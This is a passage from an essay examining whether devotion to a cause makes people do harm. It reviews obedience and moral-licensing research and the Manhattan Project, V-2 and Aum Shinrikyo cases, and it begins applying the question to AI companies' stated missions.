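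The volunteers' later accounts are equally hard to interpret. Birney and colleagues cite an analysis of interviews with 46 volunteers, in which 11 said without prompting that they had continued because the experiment was important. Haslam and Reicher replied to the analysts in *A truth that does not always speak its name* (2018), arguing that the accounts were still mainly about trust in the experimenter, which can itself be a sign of a shared identity. But a volunteer could trust an expert's assurance that the shocks were safe without caring much about science, and if that kind of trust also counts as support for the theory, interviews can hardly provide evidence against it.

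### Orders and appeals to science

When a volunteer hesitated, Milgram's experimenter used up to four set replies in a fixed order, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". In Jerry Burger's later replication, 64 per cent of people continued after hearing the first reply, 46 per cent after the second, 10 per cent after the third and nobody after the fourth. Only people who had already resisted the first three replies heard the fourth, a direct order, so its failure doesn't show that direct orders are useless.

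In *Nothing by mere authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney avoided this problem by giving each person only one of the replies. They recruited 100 people for an online study supposedly about the brain. Participants were asked to choose one of five negative words, such as "lazy" or "cruel", to describe each of 30 groups shown in photographs. The choice was easy for the first photograph, which showed the Ku Klux Klan, but the last showed a family walking in a park. After each photograph, participants saw their assigned reply and could continue or stop.

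| Reply | Average number of pictures reached | Share who reached the last picture |
|---|---|---|
| Please continue | 21.7 | 24% |
| The experiment requires that you continue | 26.9 | 64% |
| It is absolutely essential that you continue | 23.0 | 56% |
| You have no other choice, you must continue | 19.5 | 44% |

People went furthest when they read that the experiment required them to continue, and on average stopped soonest when they read a direct order. However, the polite request had the lowest completion rate, 6 people in 25, compared with 11 in 25 for the order. Haslam and colleagues think the request and the order both failed because people need a reason to continue something they dislike.

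But almost any reason might have worked. Independent judges had rated how far each of the four replies appealed to science and how far it offered a justification, and the two ratings were perfectly correlated. The experiment therefore can't distinguish devotion to science from a general liking for reasons. Participants' answers to questions at the end give some support for devotion. They identified fairly strongly with the goals of the research (5.0 on a seven-point scale) but not with the researchers (3.0), although 32 of the 100 never finished these questions.

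Birney and colleagues then tried to vary the cause. They told some people that the picture task would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science, assuming that neuroscience seems more like real science. Among 198 postgraduates, the neuroscience group completed an average of 22.8 pictures and the social science group 18.1. The difference was 0.49 standard deviations (*d* = 0.49). By convention, psychologists call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

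The effect shrank to 0.26 in a second study, among the 396 people who had clearly understood the task, and disappeared when the analysis included all 520 participants. A third study, with 382 people, found no difference. Birney and colleagues suggest that the Covid-19 pandemic had raised the standing of social science by then. That is possible, but they also found no sign that people who thought the study more worthwhile completed more pictures (r = 0.08 in the third study). In that study, the number of pictures completed was weakly linked to feeling an obligation to the researchers (r = 0.15) and to being there mainly for the money (r = 0.16).

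So the people who were there for the £1.50 fee went about as far as those who felt a duty. A fourth study found almost no overall correlation between seeing the research as proper science and continuing (r = 0.01). Birney and colleagues did find indirect links, in which people who saw it as proper science were happier to have taken part, and happier people did more. But people who have just described 30 groups in insulting terms have a reason to feel that doing so served a purpose. Together, these experiments are fairly good evidence that people want a reason to do something they dislike, but rather weak evidence that a nobler cause makes them do more of it.

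Identifying with a group can also make people defy authority. *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* describes a mock prison that Haslam and Reicher ran for the BBC. They randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners. The prisoners came to identify with one another, successfully challenged the guards and set up a more equal system. Later a highly committed group of participants grew dissatisfied with that system and plotted to replace it with a much harsher hierarchy.

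### Killing a fish for medical research

In *Sacrificing Animals in the Name of Scientific Authority* (2021), the French psychologists Laurent Bègue and Kevin Vezirian asked people to help with research on learning by giving a toxic chemical to a 53-centimetre fish. The fish was a robot, but participants thought it was alive. The drug was supposed to help research on Alzheimer's disease, the two explain in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Each of 12 buttons injected another dose into the tank. Labels put the fish's chance of dying at 33 per cent for the third button, 50 per cent for the sixth and 100 per cent for the twelfth, and a monitor showed its heart in distress.

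Faunalytics' *Scientific Authority Increases Support For Animal Experimentation* reports that 23 per cent of the 151 people in the first study refused to begin and 55 per cent gave all 12 doses. Before the second study, half of the 150 participants wrote about why science was important, what they liked about it and what they had in common with scientists. The other half wrote about what was wrong with science and how they differed from scientists. Overall, 28 per cent refused to begin and 44.5 per cent gave every dose. The group that had praised science gave significantly more doses.

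With about 75 people in each group, a difference has to be roughly a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.32) to be significant on the usual test. Studies of this size therefore tend to exaggerate any real effect they detect, because smaller estimates don't reach significance. The experiment also had no neutral group, so it's possible that criticising science made people more reluctant to hurt the fish and praising it made no difference. In that case, the experiment would provide little evidence about believers.

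To look for the reasoning behind the behaviour, Bègue and Vezirian also surveyed 1,598 people. Those with more favourable attitudes to science were more likely to accept "instrumental harm", the idea that hurting some people can be right if it serves a greater good. Berlin feared the same kind of reasoning in people who believed in a perfect society. But the survey can't show that admiring science makes people accept such trade-offs, because people who already accept them may be more drawn to science.

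Killing the fish may not have meant setting a scruple aside, either. Someone who approves of animal research can give all 12 doses with a clear conscience, and many ethics committees would accept a fish's death for progress on dementia. Participants who thought humans more valuable than other species also gave more doses, as did those who favoured hierarchy between social groups. Their beliefs about the victim seem to have mattered as well as their feelings about the cause, much as with the planters who would enslave Africans but not Europeans.

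### Credit for good deeds

In the fish experiment, the harm was supposed to serve the cause. Psychologists have also proposed that a good cause can encourage wrongdoing that does nothing to advance it, an effect called moral licensing. Someone who gives generously to charity might feel that the gift entitles them to cheat on an expenses claim. The good deeds can be the person's own or those of a group they belong to.

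The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested whether a good cause loosens scruples among people doing paid work. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, they set up a firm, hired more than 1,500 workers for a short job and told some of them that the firm would give money to charity. The donations raised the number of workers who shirked by 24 per cent. If 25 workers in every 100 would have shirked anyway, 31 would shirk with the donations. This is better evidence about workplaces than most laboratory studies, because the workers thought it was an ordinary job and their cheating cost the employer money.

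List and Momeni think that working for a charitable firm gave people a licence to misbehave, but resentment could also explain the misbehaviour. *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* describes an experiment in which an employer tied its donations to workers' performance. Workers put in less effort than they did with no incentive, and effort fell most among those who didn't care about charities. The researchers had predicted this because such donations look like a way to get more out of staff. If List and Momeni's workers reacted the same way, they were punishing an employer they saw as cynical, and the good cause had not loosened their scruples.

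The wider evidence for moral licensing has become much weaker since the idea became popular. In Benoît Monin and Dale Miller's original experiments, published in 2001, people who had first picked a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. Dozens of studies followed, on subjects from green shopping to cheating, and a 2015 meta-analysis put the average effect at *d* = 0.31. But journals prefer to publish positive results, which inflates such averages. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this with two methods, which gave effects of 0.18 and −0.05 (practically zero). They thought the first figure might be too high and the second too low.

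Attempts to repeat individual experiments have mostly failed. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports studies with 105, 150 and 940 participants, none of which confirmed an earlier finding that people give less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. One large project did replicate Monin and Miller's experiment, with a smaller effect. But an assessment of a later replication, *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, called the result "a resounding non-replication".

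To avoid the objection that replicators pick weak studies, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, chose studies to replicate at random from about 110 eligible ones and used two and a half times as many participants as the originals. Licensing appeared in 73 per cent of the original findings but in only 2 of the 25 replication findings, one of them marginally. Five showed the opposite pattern, in which people behaved better after a good deed, and 18 showed no effect.

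These replications all took place online, which may have affected their results. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and separated them by whether anyone was watching. After a correction for publication bias, the effect was about zero when nobody was watching, but about half a standard deviation when participants knew they could be seen. Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing depends on reputation, because people who have shown others that they are good can get away with behaving a little worse.

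This explanation would account for the online failures, but only 11 results, from 546 people, came from experiments with explicit observation, and the plausible range for the effect runs from 0 to 0.79. Rotella and colleagues also left out studies in which people take credit for someone else's good deeds, so their findings don't settle what happened among List and Momeni's workers. Licensing may also depend on what a study measures. In a meta-analysis of 217 results, Ferguson (2024) found it reliably only in studies that measured bad behaviour, rather than a shortage of good behaviour. The one licensing result that Donnelly and colleagues clearly reproduced fits this pattern, since it concerned people under-reporting their income.

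If Rotella and colleagues are right, a cynic can benefit from licensing as much as a believer can, because licensing requires a good reputation. A company can acquire one by donating to charity, whatever its managers believe. Licensing also predicts fairly minor lapses. They write that nobody should expect people to steal a car after giving to charity.

### What moral conviction does to respect for rules

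Linda Skitka and her colleagues measure the moral convictions people already have, so their work bears more directly on true believers than experiments that give people a cause for ten minutes. They have found that these convictions weaken people's attachment to fair procedures. In an experiment by Skitka and Houston (2001), people read about a murder defendant who was either executed after a full trial or killed by a vigilante before the trial. When readers knew that he was guilty, they judged his death about equally fair either way. The trial mattered to them mainly when his guilt was uncertain.

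The same thing happened in a real dispute. In April 2000 armed federal agents seized Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy, from his relatives in Miami to return him to his father. Skitka and Mullen (2002) surveyed Americans before the raid, after it and again once the boy was back in Cuba. People with strong moral convictions about the case based their judgment of the government's fairness mostly on whether they agreed with the outcome. Their earlier views of the procedure made little difference.

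People with a moral conviction about an issue are also less willing to defer to a court on it. In 2006 the United States Supreme Court upheld an Oregon law that lets doctors help terminally ill patients end their lives. Skitka, Bauman and Lytle (2009) surveyed the same national sample before and after the ruling. Those who opposed the outcome out of moral conviction were less willing to accept the decision as final, even if they had previously thought the court legitimate.

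Anger at a ruling people consider immoral may even lead them to unrelated petty dishonesty. Mullen and Nadler (2008) had students read about a legal decision and lent them pens to fill in a questionnaire. Students were more likely to keep the pen if the decision had gone against their moral convictions. Keeping the pen was a very minor wrong, and it did nothing for the cause.

But moral conviction also makes people harder to push into something they think is wrong. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) put students who opposed torture into what looked like an online discussion where everyone else supported it. Many softened their opposition, but students with stronger moral convictions softened theirs less. Most of Battalion 101 yielded to this kind of pressure. So the same trait could lead one person to excuse a lynching and another to refuse to torture, depending on what the conviction is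 about.

Members who are morally certain of the right outcome are a risk to an organisation that relies on audits, courts or an outside regulator to prevent harm, because they may see those checks as obstacles. But an organisation that relies on staff to refuse bad orders needs some people with strong moral convictions. Most of these studies compare people who already differ in conviction, so upbringing or temperament could explain part of the results.

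### Offering money for sacred values

The best-known test of the argument that believers cannot be bought off comes from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) questioned about 600 Jewish settlers, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students. They first identified people who held a sacred value, meaning something they would not give up for any benefit. For a settler this could be land in the West Bank, and for a refugee the right to return to homes in what is now Israel.

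Participants then considered hypothetical peace deals. One version required their side to give up something sacred in return for peace. A second added a large material benefit, such as years of payments from abroad. In a third, which offered no material gain, the other side also made a painful symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values. Settlers, for example, might read that Palestinians would recognise a historic Jewish right to the land.

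Among people who held the issue sacred, Ginges and colleagues found that the added money increased anger and support for violence, and the symbolic concession reduced them. A negotiator who thinks everyone has a price would have expected the money to help and the symbolic gesture to do little. Dehghani and colleagues (2010) later found a similar backlash against material incentives among the small share of Iranians who regarded their country's nuclear programme as sacred.

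The Israeli and Palestinian participants were living through a violent conflict, so these results are harder to dismiss than those of a student experiment. They also offer some hope of bargaining with fanatics, because even people who refused any price became less hostile when their opponents gave up something that mattered. But Ginges and colleagues asked about imaginary deals, and nobody had to turn down real money or attack anyone. People may find it easier to denounce a bribe in a survey than to refuse one when their family needs it.

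### From the laboratory to armies and companies

People are bad at predicting how they or others would behave in such situations. Before his experiments, Milgram asked a group of psychiatrists how many volunteers would go to 450 volts, and they expected about one in a thousand. In the standard version, 65 per cent did. Survey answers can therefore understate as well as overstate the harm people will do, so experiments that record actual behaviour deserve more weight, even if the victim is a robot.

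A small average effect could still greatly increase the share of people willing to do something terrible. Suppose willingness to do harm follows a bell curve, and a good cause moves everyone 0.3 standard deviations towards it. If half of people would have gone along with a mild wrong anyway, about 62 per cent now would. The share willing to commit a terrible wrong would more than double if it began at 1 in 1,000, rising to about 2.6 in 1,000. But this assumes that the cause has the same effect on everyone, which no experiment has tested, and someone who becomes slightly more willing to insult a photograph may be no more willing to shoot anyone.

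Experimenters also assign people to groups at random, which lets them identify causes but removes selection, a large part of how organisations work. Argentina's secret police did not recruit officers at random, and people who join a company for its mission have usually thought about that mission for longer than Bègue and Vezirian's participants spent writing about science. These recruits may already have decided what they would do for the cause, so another appeal to it may not change their behaviour much. An experiment that finds no effect on ordinary volunteers therefore can't rule out a large difference between committed people and everyone else.

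Experiments also leave out the effect of time. Milgram's volunteers spent about an hour in the laboratory, and he then told them the other man was unharmed. Kopelev spent weeks among starving people and had to renew his belief each time he doubted it. Nobody can ethically recreate those conditions in an experiment, so psychologists don't know whether a cause that persuades someone to give a first shock would still persuade them after a month of seeing the results.

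## Scientists and engineers with a mission before AI

Unlike Milgram's volunteers, the physicists who built the first atomic bombs, to whom some AI developers compare themselves, worked for years and had time to change their minds. So did the engineers of Germany's V-2 missile and the doctors and scientists who joined the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo. For each group, there is evidence about what people believed, what they had to accept to do the work, who objected and what consequences they faced.

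### The fear of a German bomb

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised early in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb possible. He put the idea aside, but he was afraid German physicists would not. In *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded by the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989, he called the months that followed "mental torture". That August he visited Poland and asked his former professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on a bomb. Wertenstein found nothing wrong with his calculations and declined to advise him, but said he would not do such work himself. Rotblat got back to Liverpool just before the war began. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and he decided he had to overcome his scruples.

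Rotblat reasoned that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In a 1985 article quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005), he wrote that he had never imagined the Allies using their own, even against Germany.

Fear of a German atomic bomb also motivated other scientists. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin, drafted the August 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Sherwin told Rotblat that most people at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the American bomb, would have said they were motivated by fear of Germany. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive, had stayed in Germany.

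The fear of a German bomb was a better reason for doing something terrible than Trotsky's or Kopelev's, because events could show that it no longer applied. According to Rotblat, James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him in October 1944 that intelligence indicated the Germans were not working on a bomb. Sherwin questioned the date, because Allied investigators in Europe got direct evidence only later that year, and Los Alamos heard about it later still. But after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, nobody could think a German bomb was coming. Los Alamos tested its own bomb on 16 July. The two bombs that American aircraft dropped on Japan in August killed somewhere between 110,000 and 210,000 people.

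### Why nearly everyone stayed

Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. Rotblat had also been shocked in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, remarked over dinner that the bomb was meant to subdue the Russians, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. In 1985 Rotblat remembered Groves calling this the real purpose of the bomb, but in 1989 he remembered the weaker "one purpose". Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge.

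*Rotblat Account* gives the reasons Rotblat heard from colleagues who stayed. The most common was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared harming their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

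Rotblat was recalling conversations, some of them held long afterwards, so we can't tell from his account how many people had each motive. But curiosity, the reason he heard most, doesn't fit either the believer or the cynic. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, described something similar at the 1954 hearing after which he lost his security clearance. Explaining why he had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb once physicists had found a much better design, he said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and argue about what to do with it only after it works. He added that it had been that way with the atomic bomb. It suited Oppenheimer to present his views as technical, because his accusers suspected that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb out of disloyalty. Rotblat had no such reason to emphasise curiosity, but he had seen the same motive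 in his colleagues.

A mission can bring people to a project, and an absorbing problem can keep them there after the mission has ended. Robert Wilson, who led research in experimental physics at Los Alamos, said in a documentary many years later that he could not understand why he hadn't walked away when Germany surrendered, but that the idea had simply not been in the air.

Staying on the Manhattan Project wasn't always a failure of conscience, though. Anyone who had joined to help win the war still had that reason in May 1945, when thousands of people were dying every week in the battle of Okinawa. Rotblat's purpose was unusually narrow, since he had wanted a bomb only to deter an enemy from using one.

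### The physicists who objected

Most of the organised dissent came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists had finished their main work and had more time to think. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), scientists in Chicago formed a committee to study the question soon after they heard. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in protest at the Nazis' treatment of Jews, chaired it. He had joined the project on condition that he could put his views about using the bomb to senior officials.

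In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) advised against a surprise attack with the atomic bomb and proposed demonstrating it first. They warned that such an attack would mean "a flying start toward an unlimited armaments race". Their argument was mainly about what would happen after the war. The government's scientific advisers, Oppenheimer among them, replied that they could see no acceptable alternative to direct military use, and on 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its decision.

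Szilard made the moral case against using the bomb. The first version of his petition, reprinted as *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out atomic attacks in the present phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. Szilard softened it to win more support, and about 70 people signed the new version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them. Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before Hiroshima.

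The number of signatures probably understates how uneasy people were. When the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists that July, only 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. The largest group, 46 per cent, chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, although officials could read that option as permission to bomb a city.

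People outside the laboratories objected too. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a former financier, wrote in June that Japan should have some warning. But the best-known dissenters were people whose commitment had helped to start the work. Szilard had pressed for it in 1939. Rotblat began the research in Liverpool on his own initiative and told Sherwin this was probably why he felt more responsible than people who had been recruited. Much of the labour came from scientists whom Rotblat described as content to leave the decision to others. They had no particular reason to start the project or to try to stop it.

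Objecting was unpleasant but not very dangerous. Security officers had compiled a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could prove that many of the details were false, and the head of intelligence at Los Alamos conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. His colleagues believed he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his example could not influence them. He later moved to medical physics, where he spent the rest of his academic career.

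According to *The Man Who Tried To Halt the Atomic Bombings*, the FBI was already following Szilard when Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser to ask how to combat him. Even so, Szilard thought the risk of protesting was small. In *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded colleagues that people blamed ordinary Germans for keeping quiet about Nazi crimes, though a German who protested risked his life. He argued that American scientists had much less excuse because they risked only their superiors' displeasure.

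### Wernher von Braun and the V-2

Wernher von Braun worked in Germany, the country Szilard had in mind. He was a Prussian baron who became obsessed with space travel in his teens. His biographer, the historian Michael Neufeld (*Von Braun: Dreamer of Space, Engineer of War*, 2007), told Tedeschi in *How Much Did Wernher von Braun Know* that von Braun wanted to go into space himself and lead an expedition to the Moon. In late 1932 the German army offered to pay for his doctoral research if he worked on rockets in secret. Hitler came to power shortly afterwards and spent heavily on the army. By the age of 30, von Braun had 5,000 people working for him.

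Von Braun's mission did not require him to believe in Nazism, and Neufeld has found no evidence that he was an antisemite or cared about race theory. He joined the Nazi Party anyway, as Neufeld describes in *Wernher von Braun and the Nazis*. When the party invited him in 1937, he accepted because membership required little commitment and refusing might have damaged his career. In 1940 Heinrich Himmler invited him to become an SS officer. Von Braun consulted his army superior, Walter Dornberger, who told him that a refusal would be awkward for the missile programme, and he accepted again. Neufeld thinks he could probably have found an excuse. By 1943 he was an SS major.

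The V-2 first flew successfully in October 1942, and Hitler soon ordered its production, but the war in the east had taken most of the skilled workers. The University of Alabama in Huntsville records that the engineer Arthur Rudolph recommended concentration camp labour in April 1943. Prisoners reached the rocket centre at Peenemünde in June. After British aircraft bombed the centre in August, von Braun chaired a staff meeting that recommended building the missiles underground with camp prisoners. According to Neufeld, von Braun took no part in the earlier decisions about prisoners, but by chairing this meeting he came close to the most important one.

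Hitler and Himmler moved V-2 production to Mittelwerk, a factory in tunnels in central Germany. Until the spring of 1944, almost all the prisoners there lived underground. The White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Von Braun, the V-2, and Slave Labor* (2020) describes straw spread on cold stone and too little food and water. Von Braun went there at least a dozen times, and in 1969 he told a West German court that he had walked through the sleeping quarters. In the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld estimates that up to 25,000 people died in the whole camp system and attributes at least 10,000 of those deaths to V-2 production. Attacks with the missile killed about 5,000 people, at most half the number who died producing it.

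Von Braun's conduct towards one prisoner is the best evidence in his favour, but it also incriminates him. *Wernher von Braun and Concentration Camp Labor* (Stuhlinger and Neufeld, 2003) contains a letter he wrote on 15 August 1944 and a debate about its meaning. He had gone to the Buchenwald concentration camp to look for skilled prisoners and had arranged with the commandant to transfer them to Mittelwerk. He also asked for privileges, such as civilian clothes, for Charles Sadron, an imprisoned French physicist, so that Sadron would be more willing to work independently.

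Ernst Stuhlinger, who had worked under von Braun, recalled that the real plan was to get Sadron and a few others away to Peenemünde, and that anyone who talked about conditions at Mittelwerk risked becoming a prisoner there. Neufeld replied that there is no such plan in the letter and that Stuhlinger was recalling events nearly sixty years old. He added that a man can mean well and still share responsibility for the crimes of his organisation. Sadron wrote in 1947 that von Braun had been "almost generous" to him. He had flatly refused the offer, according to Stuhlinger because he did not want better treatment than his fellow prisoners.

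By then, an engineer who protested was in danger. In March 1944 the Gestapo had arrested von Braun, apparently because he had said at a party that Germany would probably lose the war and that he would prefer to build a spaceship. Dornberger and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, got him out by insisting that he was needed for the V-2. But refusing would have been much safer in 1937, or even in 1940, before he knew about any prisoners. Neufeld says von Braun "sleep-walked into a Faustian bargain", and each thing he agreed to made the next harder to refuse.

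The arrest is also evidence of what he believed. After the war he had good reason to tell Americans that he had only ever wanted to reach space, but in 1944 he was jailed for the same remark. It seems fair to call him a true believer in spaceflight and a careerist in politics. We can't tell which motive was stronger, because he never had to choose between them. Only governments would pay for large rockets, so leaving the army programme would have ended both his career and his best chance of reaching space. He later built missiles for the United States Army just as willingly.

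Von Braun's belief in spaceflight gave him a reason to accept money from whoever offered it. It did not require him to hurt anyone, but it included no rule about how to treat prisoners. Like the Bolsheviks' humane aims, it left people who were useful or in the way without protection. The regime also got poor value from his devotion. A reviewer of Neufeld's biography in The New York Review of Books, who heard V-2s explode during the war, pointed out that each cost Germany at least as much as a modern fighter aircraft, and remembered counting every explosion as one fighter wasted.

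### How Aum Shinrikyo made killing an act of compassion

Aum Shinrikyo, unlike von Braun's circle, taught its members that killing could benefit the victim. It began in the 1980s as a yoga and meditation group led by Shoko Asahara, a partially blind teacher. Several of his senior followers had been successful. Ikuo Hayashi gave up a career as a heart specialist, and Yoshinobu Aoyama had been the youngest person ever to pass the Japanese bar examination. Fair Observer's *Aum Shinrikyo’s Spiritual Journey From Meditation to Mass Murder* (2015) rejects the common explanation that Aum had brainwashed them. It argues that they were sincere believers who found careers and consumption empty. It adds that many other recruits left soon after joining, which would be odd if Aum could control minds.

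Asahara at first taught that Aum could peacefully prevent an apocalypse by training 30,000 advanced practitioners before the end of the century. Aum never came near that number, and he blamed the public for rejecting the truth, much as Stalin had blamed saboteurs for grain shortfalls.

In late 1988 a follower died during harsh training that Asahara had prescribed. The leaders hid the death, because a scandal might have stopped the government from recognising Aum as a religion, and recognition brought prestige and tax advantages. Shuji Taguchi, a friend of the dead man, then talked about leaving. In February 1989 five members strangled him on Asahara's orders, according to the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999), excerpted in Apologetics Index's *Aum Shinrikyo*.

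Asahara justified these deaths with a doctrine called poa. In Tibetan Buddhism, poa is a practice that helps a dying person's consciousness towards a better rebirth, but Asahara extended it to people who were not dying. He taught that anyone who opposed the truth was accumulating bad karma and would suffer for ages in hell, and that an enlightened guru could see this and end the person's life before the karma grew worse. By this reasoning, Taguchi's killers had saved him from the karmic consequences of going to the police.

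Later that year Asahara chose Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor, to help kill Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was investigating the group. Nakagawa later said he had felt elated, because he believed only a spiritually advanced person could save somebody by killing them. In November 1989 he and others murdered Sakamoto, his wife and their baby son.

Nakagawa is about as close as a real person could be to the tormentors with clear consciences whom C. S. Lewis feared. Aum's doctrine of poa also went further than the reasoning Isaiah Berlin described. Someone who sacrifices a thousand people for a perfect society has to admit that those people lose something, and may wonder whether the gain is worth it, whereas a member of Aum who accepted poa believed that the victims lost nothing by being killed.

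But belief was not the only cause. Asahara's first motive for silencing Taguchi seems to have been to protect the organisation, and he developed the justification around the killing. Some members also killed under threat. In 1994 Asahara forced a young man, under threat of death, to kill Kotaro Ochida, a defector who had come back to help rescue the man's sick mother. Lifton told Lawrence Shainberg, in an interview for the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle*, that most ordinary members did not know about the weapons or the plans for violence.

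Scholars disagree about whether Asahara believed his own teaching. Lifton thought he was both a believer and a con man, because some people can believe their own version of events while manipulating everyone else. Radicalisation Research's *Destroying the world to save It* objects that Aum's main doctrines appeared early and grew out of Asahara's own religious outlook. Either way, like Hume's priests, he had followers who would have died or killed for him.

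### What devotion did to Aum's competence

By the early 1990s Asahara was preparing for a final war, and his educated followers were trying to make weapons for it. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues investigated this work for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, partly by interviewing former leaders of the group (*Aum Shinrikyo*, 2011). Devotion helped Aum keep trying after failures that would have discouraged most people. Danzig found it striking "that they kept coming back to this", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

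In other ways devotion made the group less competent. Senior members exaggerated the progress of their projects to win Asahara's favour, so he made decisions with poor information about what worked. Chinese officials had exaggerated harvests in the same way, though mostly out of fear. Asahara's trusted followers ran the programmes and did routine jobs such as driving the trucks, which kept the work secret but left few outsiders able to point out mistakes. The Japanese police were remarkably slow to act against Aum, but their occasional interventions frightened its paranoid leaders into shelving the programmes several times.

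Aum still released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed at least 20 people and made thousands ill. Lifton describes the subway attack as a hurried response to news of a coming police raid, and says Asahara had planned a far larger attack for that November. A cynic would have been very unlikely to attempt such attacks, since there was no money in them and discovery meant ruin. Aum's members attempted them out of devotion, which probably also kept the death toll down.

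Members who voiced doubts risked harsher punishment than anyone at Los Alamos did, as the cases of Taguchi and Ochida had shown. Even survivors found it hard to break with Asahara afterwards. Former members told Lifton that Asahara was a criminal, then wondered aloud whether he had been their guru in an earlier life. Nakagawa, whom Japan executed along with Asahara in 2018, eventually called him a "criminal" in a memoir, according to Japan Today's *Ex-Aum cult member on death row calls founder 'criminal' in memoir* (2016).

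### What three notorious cases leave out

Like the three revolutions, these cases can't show how often people with a mission do harm. They do show that intelligence and sincerity don't reliably prevent harm, and that committed people can object, as Szilard, Rotblat and Taguchi did.

Comparing the death tolls would be misleading. The Manhattan Project's scientists were the least fanatical of the three groups and the most willing to argue with their government, but they built by far the deadliest weapon. They had an enormous budget and an air force to drop the bombs, while Aum had a few laboratories and some trucks. Historians still dispute whether the atomic bombings shortened the war enough to save more lives than they took, and there is no similar argument for Aum's attacks.

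People who refused at the start are missing from all three stories. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission, turned down an invitation to join the British bomb team in 1943 and said she would have nothing to do with a bomb. Because she never joined, she doesn't appear in counts of who left. There must have been German engineers who avoided weapons work and Japanese doctors who tried one of Asahara's yoga classes and did not return, but few of them left any record.

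Projects that stopped in time also get less attention. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because the experiments might create dangerous microbes. These scientists cared about the research, and some were giving up a lead in it. As far as anyone knows, almost everyone complied. The experiments resumed after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 agreed on safety precautions. The biologists had two advantages over the physicists of 1944. They could discuss the risks in public, and no enemy was trying to get there first.

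## Do AI developers believe in their stated mission?

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed the entrepreneur Elon Musk to suggest "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They and several others launched OpenAI that December. The email appears in *OpenAI email archives*, a collection of messages that became public largely through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

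OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI here means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 and now owned by Google, set out to "solve intelligence" and use it to solve everything else. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to help the world get safely through the transition to very powerful AI. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and said its purpose was to understand the universe.

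Any company can publish a noble mission. Its leaders might believe that AGI is coming and will change everything, but not that it is dangerous. Or they might believe all of this and still care more about getting rich than about who benefits from AGI.

### What they said before there was money in it

Several founders talked about the danger long before they had products to sell. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, published by If Anyone Builds It as part of a campaign against building superhuman AI, collects some of their statements. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has more recently put the chance of a civilisation-scale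 catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was still saying that a slightly slower pace of AI development might be good, and Amodei agreed, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

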